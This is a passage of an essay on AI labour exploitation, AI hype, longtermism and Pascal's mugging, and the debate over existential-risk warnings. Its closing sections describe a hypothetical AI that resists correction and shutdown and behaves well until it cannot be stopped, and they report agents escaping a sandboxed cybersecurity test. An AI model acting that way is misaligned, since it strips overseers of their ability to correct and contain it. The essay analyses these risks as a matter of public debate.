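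The national average is a poor comparison too. It includes rural areas, where living is cheaper than in Nairobi, and many data workers are graduates who had hoped for something better. One graduate told Fairwork that he worked more than 45 hours a week to support a family of four. His salary lasted two weeks of each month, and he borrowed from moneylenders to get through the rest. Jiju stresses that such workers know they are getting a bad deal, but they have nowhere else to go.

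An employer can exploit workers even when it offers them the best job available, because their lack of alternatives is what allows it to pay so little. In Sama's case, better pay would have cost the client, OpenAI, little. If Sama had doubled its lowest wage to $2.64 an hour and passed on the whole increase, OpenAI's hourly bill would have risen from $12.50 to $13.82, or about 11%, ignoring tax.

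The more serious difficulty is that companies can move the work. Mark Graham, Fairwork's director, points out in the University of Oxford's *The hidden cost of AI* (2024) that if regulation raises costs in Kenya, the jobs can go to India. The 1,108 people who lost their jobs at Sama may not see that loss as an escape from exploitation. The risk of relocation is a good reason to put the duty on the companies that buy the work, wherever it is done. Fairwork offers to audit and certify their supply chains, and Ergin hopes they will be pushed to take part by the EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, which requires large companies to check their suppliers for abuses. She expected it to take effect in 2026, but the EU had already postponed companies' duties until 2028 or later.

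### Crawford's *Atlas of AI*

Low wages are one part of Crawford's larger argument in *Atlas of AI* (2021). She describes AI as an extractive industry that takes minerals from the earth, data from everyone and cheap labour from people with little power. In her first chapter she visits a lithium mine in Silver Peak, Nevada. She argues that mining has always been profitable because other people bear the harm it does, such as poisoned water and illness among miners. She thinks AI works the same way. Its customers see a "cloud" and not the mines, warehouses and labelling offices that keep it running.

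Lithium is a weaker example of AI's use of resources than it seems, because demand for it comes largely from cars, which would need it even without AI. By Crawford's own figures, a Tesla Model S needs about 138 pounds of lithium and a smartphone needs three-tenths of an ounce, so one car battery contains about as much as 7,360 phones. Electricity is a better example. Data centres could use 27% of Ireland's supply by 2028, according to a forecast in Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics Feeding the Machine*, although they also do a lot of work unrelated to AI.

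Her evidence on labour is stronger. She cites a survey by the United Nations' International Labour Organization of 3,500 people in 75 countries who did small online tasks. Most were highly educated, yet a substantial number earned less than their local minimum wage.

Crawford connects the hidden labour to hype through what she calls "Potemkin AI", after the fake villages that supposedly impressed visitors to rural Russia. The start-up x.ai sold a digital assistant named Amy that could "magically" schedule meetings, but contract workers were checking and rewriting Amy's emails, sometimes in fourteen-hour shifts. Facebook's assistant M similarly relied on people. If customers and investors believe that a machine is doing the work, the company gets the credit and the workers are in a poor position to ask for more. Asia's second job suggests that the practice continued after Amy.

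### How much of it is hype?

Philosophy Tube is still right to complain that "AI" names "a lot of very different tools". A face scanner, a credit-scoring formula and a chatbot have different strengths and fail in different ways, even though a single general model can now do many jobs that once needed separate programs. The shared name helps sellers because a weak product can benefit from the reputation of a strong one.

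Saying that AI's abilities are mostly an illusion, with hidden people doing the real work, is a much bigger claim. One way to test it is to imagine that the workers all went home. Amy would have stopped answering emails, but ChatGPT would keep working because its training has already changed the model and nobody needs to help with each reply. Sama's labellers stopped working for OpenAI nine months before ChatGPT was released. Crawford is right that both kinds of system depend on human labour, but only in Amy's case were people doing work that was presented as automated.

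The results of 2026 make the illusion theory very hard to believe. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. According to *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. A computer has checked the proof. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. Their dispute over credit does not affect the proof's correctness. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes moving a program of about 535,000 lines into another programming language in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Anthropic's model Claude.

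None of this means that every product labelled "AI" is good. A proof about fluids is not evidence that a hiring program can recognise a good candidate, so buyers still need to test the particular tool.

The results also don't excuse the way companies treat data workers. Victorian cotton mills produced good cloth while ruining their workers' health. The case for better pay doesn't depend on AI being a fraud, and is stronger if AI works, because a company with a working product has less excuse for paying the people who helped build it $1.32 an hour.

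## Existential risk, longtermism and whose interests the warnings serve

Early in the Philosophy Tube video on AI, Thorn sets aside AGI alignment, saying "AGI does not currently exist", and promises to return to it, but the published transcript ends before she does. AGI's absence in 2023 justified starting with the tools people were using, but it was a poor reason to ignore AGI, since towns build flood defences before the river rises. Whether the money and anxiety she mentions are worthwhile depends on how likely the danger is and how much the spending reduces it.

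She gives her views on that kind of reasoning in *The Rich Have Their Own Ethics*, a video released on 24 February 2023, almost eight months before the AI video. It introduces effective altruism after the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange of Sam Bankman-Fried, who had been one of the movement's biggest donors. About 15 of its 40 minutes deal with longtermism, mainly as presented by the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill in *What We Owe the Future* and Toby Ord in *The Precipice*.

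Thorn argues that the movement's way of calculating how much good an action does can justify absurd choices. She also thinks that people who insist on measuring results will neglect political change, because its effects are hard to measure in advance, and that business influence settles questions that measurement can't. She complains that MacAskill and Ord write about humanity's potential but say almost nothing about "whose vision of the future gets listened to".

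That last complaint applies to alignment, because an AI that does exactly what its makers want is no comfort to people the makers ignore. One viewer, who claimed to be qualified in AI, commented under the earlier video that the real danger was an AI that never disobeys its masters and makes them richer and more powerful forever.

### Pascal's mugging

Thorn attacks the expected value calculation, which multiplies the size of a benefit by the chance of getting it. A one-in-ten chance of saving 50 people has an expected value of five lives, so someone who always chooses the option with the highest expected value would prefer it to saving four people for certain. In the thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises an enormous benefit in return. You are almost sure the stranger is lying. But however small a chance you give the promise, the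 stranger can name a benefit big enough to make up for it, and someone following the rule would then hand over the wallet.

In Thorn's version, the benefit is that "Super Hitler", who would doom the future, is never born. The chance of this is one in a trillion, and the future contains more than a trillion people. Multiplying the two gives an expected benefit of more than one life, which is worth more than a wallet. Some longtermists have imagined futures with 10<sup>42</sup> lives, and at that size the same chance would be worth 10<sup>30</sup> lives, far more than any ordinary charity could save.

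*Some Reflections on Philosophy Tube's "The Rich Have Their Own Ethics"*, one of the replies by effective altruists, objects that longtermists don't think the danger is tiny. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at one in six, about 167 billion times higher than one in a trillion. His figure covers all causes and is a personal judgement, so it could easily be wrong. But even if it is 100 times too high, the chance is still one in 600, and few people would board a plane with those odds of crashing. A one-in-six risk would also matter without a vast future at stake, because a one-in-six chance of losing the eight billion people now alive amounts to about 1.3 billion expected deaths.

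This answers the charge that existential risk is too unlikely to bother with, but a donor also needs to know how much a particular gift would lower the risk. Suppose a research programme costs $1 billion and cuts the risk of extinction by one in a thousand (both figures are invented). A gift of $1,000 pays for a millionth of the programme, so its share of the reduction is one in a billion. Counting only the roughly eight billion people alive today, that is worth eight lives, at $125 each, which would be extremely cheap.

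Suppose instead that the programme cuts the risk by only one in a million. The donor's share falls to one in a trillion, which is Thorn's number. The gift then saves an expected 0.008 of a life among people now living, or one life per $125,000, while effective altruists usually estimate that the best malaria charities can save a life for a few thousand dollars. The gift looks better than malaria nets only if the donor also counts a trillion future people. So the case for this kind of work can be either common sense or close to a Pascal's mugging, depending on how much the work reduces the risk, and nobody has a reliable estimate of that.

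A donation can be reasonable even if it contributes only a small share of the effect. Voting makes sense for the same reason, since many votes together decide an election even though one vote almost never does. The comparison works only if the donations reduce the risk, and one commenter on *Some Reflections* doubted that anyone could know this. Research meant to prevent a dangerous AI might help to produce one. If a donation is as likely to raise the risk as to lower it by the same amount, its expected value is zero, however many people will live in the future.

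Another commenter argued that the suspicious probability is the chance that the future will be enormous. A high, persistent risk of extinction makes such a future less likely. The review's author mistakenly estimated that a steady population of 10 billion would take 800 years to add a trillion people, but with 80-year lives it would take 8,000. If humanity faced Ord's one-in-six risk in each of those 80 centuries, its chance of surviving them all would be about one in two million. Longtermists can reply that the danger is temporary and that people will be much safer if they get through this century. Their argument depends on that assumption, which is harder to support than the claim that extinction would be terrible.

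### What effective altruists accepted and rejected

Some effective altruists accepted several of the video's criticisms. *Some Reflections* agrees that *What We Owe the Future* deals thinly with AI risk, and that effective altruists may have underestimated the danger of leaving decisions about the distant future to a small, unrepresentative group. Other members of the movement thought the strongest part of the video was its criticism of how the movement's institutions run themselves.

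They were less persuaded that effective altruists favour whatever is easy to measure. In 2019, only 28–32% of the most engaged members clearly worked on short-term, easily measured projects, although about 70% of the money went to near-term work. Thorn's objection therefore fits the movement's spending better than its members' careers. It is also hard to reconcile with her attack on longtermism, since anyone who funded only measurable results would never pay to protect people who may live thousands of years from now.

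Some reviewers thought she had overlooked the downsides of her own alternative. Money spent on changing the economic system can't also buy medicine, so its supporters have to argue that the eventual gains justify the deaths in the meantime. She also said that MacAskill's book barely discusses reproductive rights. It does say that governments should not ban abortion or limit access to contraception, though one commenter found the passage so brief that it seemed like an afterthought.

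The most important correction is that many people who work on existential risk are not longtermists, or are only mildly so. They want to protect themselves, their children and everyone else alive. Pascal's mugging is a serious problem for arguments that depend on a trillion unborn people, but it has little force against a parent who thinks AI may kill her children in 2035.

### Do extinction warnings distract people?

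Critics of these warnings often conflate the claims that they distract from present harms, that companies use them to sell products or shape regulation, and that they are false. A warning can be true even if it distracts from other harms or a company makes money from it. In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and contrasted "fearmongering narratives" with "serious discussion about actual risks", as quoted in *Big bang, low bar*. The editorial's use of "actual" implies that the warnings are false, since extinction would also be an actual risk if they were true. Once that is assumed, the complaint about distraction needs no further argument.

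The distraction argument is the main cause of the quarrel between AI ethics and AI safety. Häggström, who leans towards safety, expected each side to accuse the other of stealing attention, but he found that calls for the other side to step back came overwhelmingly from AI ethics. He quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who thinks AI replacing humanity is the more serious threat but also says bias and discrimination "need to be confronted urgently". Häggström points out that attention isn't necessarily fixed. Alarm about extinction could leave less attention for bias, or it could make people take all the dangers of AI more seriously.

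Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this with three online experiments on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group saw five news headlines, with opening paragraphs, about AI as a catastrophic risk, a second saw five about its immediate harms, a third saw five about its benefits, and a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how serious they would be.

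The catastrophic headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, they also raised the rating of AI's capability to cause such harms by 0.18 points. One result in the second experiment suggested that the headlines distracted people from present harms, whose impact they rated 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That difference was just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and it disappeared in the third and largest experiment. In every group, people thought AI more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

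This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument, in which a reader frightened of extinction stops caring about bias. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, goes too far in treating the experiments as a refutation of the whole idea. Hoes is more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. The control group read nothing, whereas in a real newspaper a story about extinction may replace one about hiring software. Readers' continued concern also does little for a Kenyan data worker if regulators and funders have turned their attention elsewhere.

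Effects on institutions are harder to test. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts the experimental result but notes that it leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The best evidence for distraction is the British government's AI Safety Summit of November 2023, which concentrated on extreme risks. As evidence against it, *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) points to President Biden's 2023 executive order, which covered bias, fraud and job losses, and to California, where the governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks. One of the paper's authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, but anyone can check the order and the bills.

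AI ethics groups also continued to receive funding. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, $1.33 million, more than twice its 2021 grant. This makes it hard to believe that extinction warnings deprived the field of money, though it doesn't show that they helped, because ChatGPT had made every question about AI more prominent.

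The warnings may have been too weak to draw much attention away from other issues. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). They argue that talk of extinction had not produced lasting public action, and they found that concern rose more when messages dealt with jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, campaigners worried about extinction have a practical reason to talk about present harms as well.

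### What companies gain from the warnings

An AI company that warns of extinction is also advertising how powerful its products may become. Dai argues in *The Artificiality of Alignment* that this publicity draws attention to AI as capable of making important decisions, and so encourages people to hand those decisions over. In *Doing good in an age of big tech and declining democracy*, Crary (2026) calls longtermism the "main ideological instrument" big AI companies use to launder their reputations, since it presents building AGI as philanthropy.

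Dai also criticises alignment research, in which companies train chatbots on people's preferences in the name of "helpfulness, harmlessness, and honesty". She compares this to a focus group, and suspects that it produces a chatbot that sounds good rather than one that is good. When she asked ChatGPT and Claude to describe an Asian woman student whose name began with M, they produced "Mei Ling" and "Mei Chen", both shy and studious. Her example shows that polite models can still produce stereotypes. It doesn't show that the research is useless against larger dangers, because a method can make a product both more pleasant and safer, and Dai does not want the research to stop.

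In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement, organised by the non-profit Center for AI Safety, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Signing demanded little of them, since the statement named no law and did not oblige anyone to slow down, and it made them look important and responsible. Dai notes that OpenAI was lobbying for lighter regulation while publicly calling for more government involvement. That supports the suspicion that the company wanted credit for caution without tighter regulation.

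But company bosses did not invent the warning, and many of those who signed had nothing to sell. Hinton had left Google that month to criticise the industry freely. It would also be odd for a company that wants to avoid regulation to warn of extinction. Swoboda and colleagues observe that industries such as tobacco and energy have usually played down the dangers of their products. They also cite a 2024 whistleblower complaint that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop staff from telling regulators about safety risks. A company can warn about its future products in general terms and still keep quiet about specific problems with its current ones.

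Dai and Crary are right that a company can exploit warnings about extinction, but some of the companies' critics share the fear. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI worried about its turn towards profit. Anthropic argues that it has to work with the most powerful models to understand their risks, but it also has to sell them. Dai notes that many people who worry about existential risk object to both companies' commercial focus, much as she does.

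A speaker's interest also doesn't settle whether a claim is true. A firm that sells smoke alarms profits from fear of fire, but fire is still a real danger. The firm's interest is a reason to check its claims against the fire brigade's records. The same applies to people who dismiss the danger from AI. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, said that speculation about the future should not crowd out current problems. Meta was also building AI and stood to lose from strict rules on advanced models.

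### Are the warnings false?

The case for taking the warnings seriously starts with human intelligence, which evolution produced by trial and error. Häggström argues that it would be strange if this process had happened to reach the upper limit, so engineers can probably build something much more capable. It is difficult to specify exactly what such a system should do, just as King Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then could not eat. Even without hating anyone, a system with a slightly wrong goal would have reasons to resist correction, because almost any goal is easier to achieve by staying switched on, gathering resources and keeping the goal unchanged. If the system understood that people would shut it down, it might behave well until they no longer could.

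Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher, finds it implausible that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. Häggström answers a similar objection by distinguishing knowing what people value from valuing it. A con artist, for example, may understand a victim's hopes perfectly without caring about them.

A better objection is that the argument has many steps. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) criticises two 2025 works that treat disaster as nearly certain, and identifies three links in their reasoning: an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving itself), superintelligence, and lethal misalignment. To be 90% sure of the conclusion, a person would need to be about 97% sure of each link, given the ones before it, and few people have evidence that good. But someone who gives each link only a 20% chance still gets a risk of 0.8%. In a survey that Hoes and Gilardi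 cite, the median machine learning researcher put the chance of an outcome such as extinction at 5%. These numbers are guesses, but they are high enough to justify a lot of work on prevention.

Sceptics also say that people would have many chances to intervene. A superintelligent system would need electricity, chips and repairs, and it would depend on humans for them until robots ran the whole economy. Dai adds that every catastrophe scenario requires people to give algorithms power over important decisions and resources. This is probably the strongest reason for hope, because it means disaster isn't inevitable, but people would have to notice the danger in time and be willing to give up the profits. In July 2026 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated for a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to an investigation by the evaluator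 METR.

The psychologist Steven Pinker, a long-standing sceptic about AI doom, wrote that the way to deal with a malevolent, all-powerful computer is simple: "don't build one". Many people who warn of extinction have moved some way towards this advice. Häggström describes a growing feeling in the AI safety community that alignment research is no longer enough and that developers may also have to slow down.
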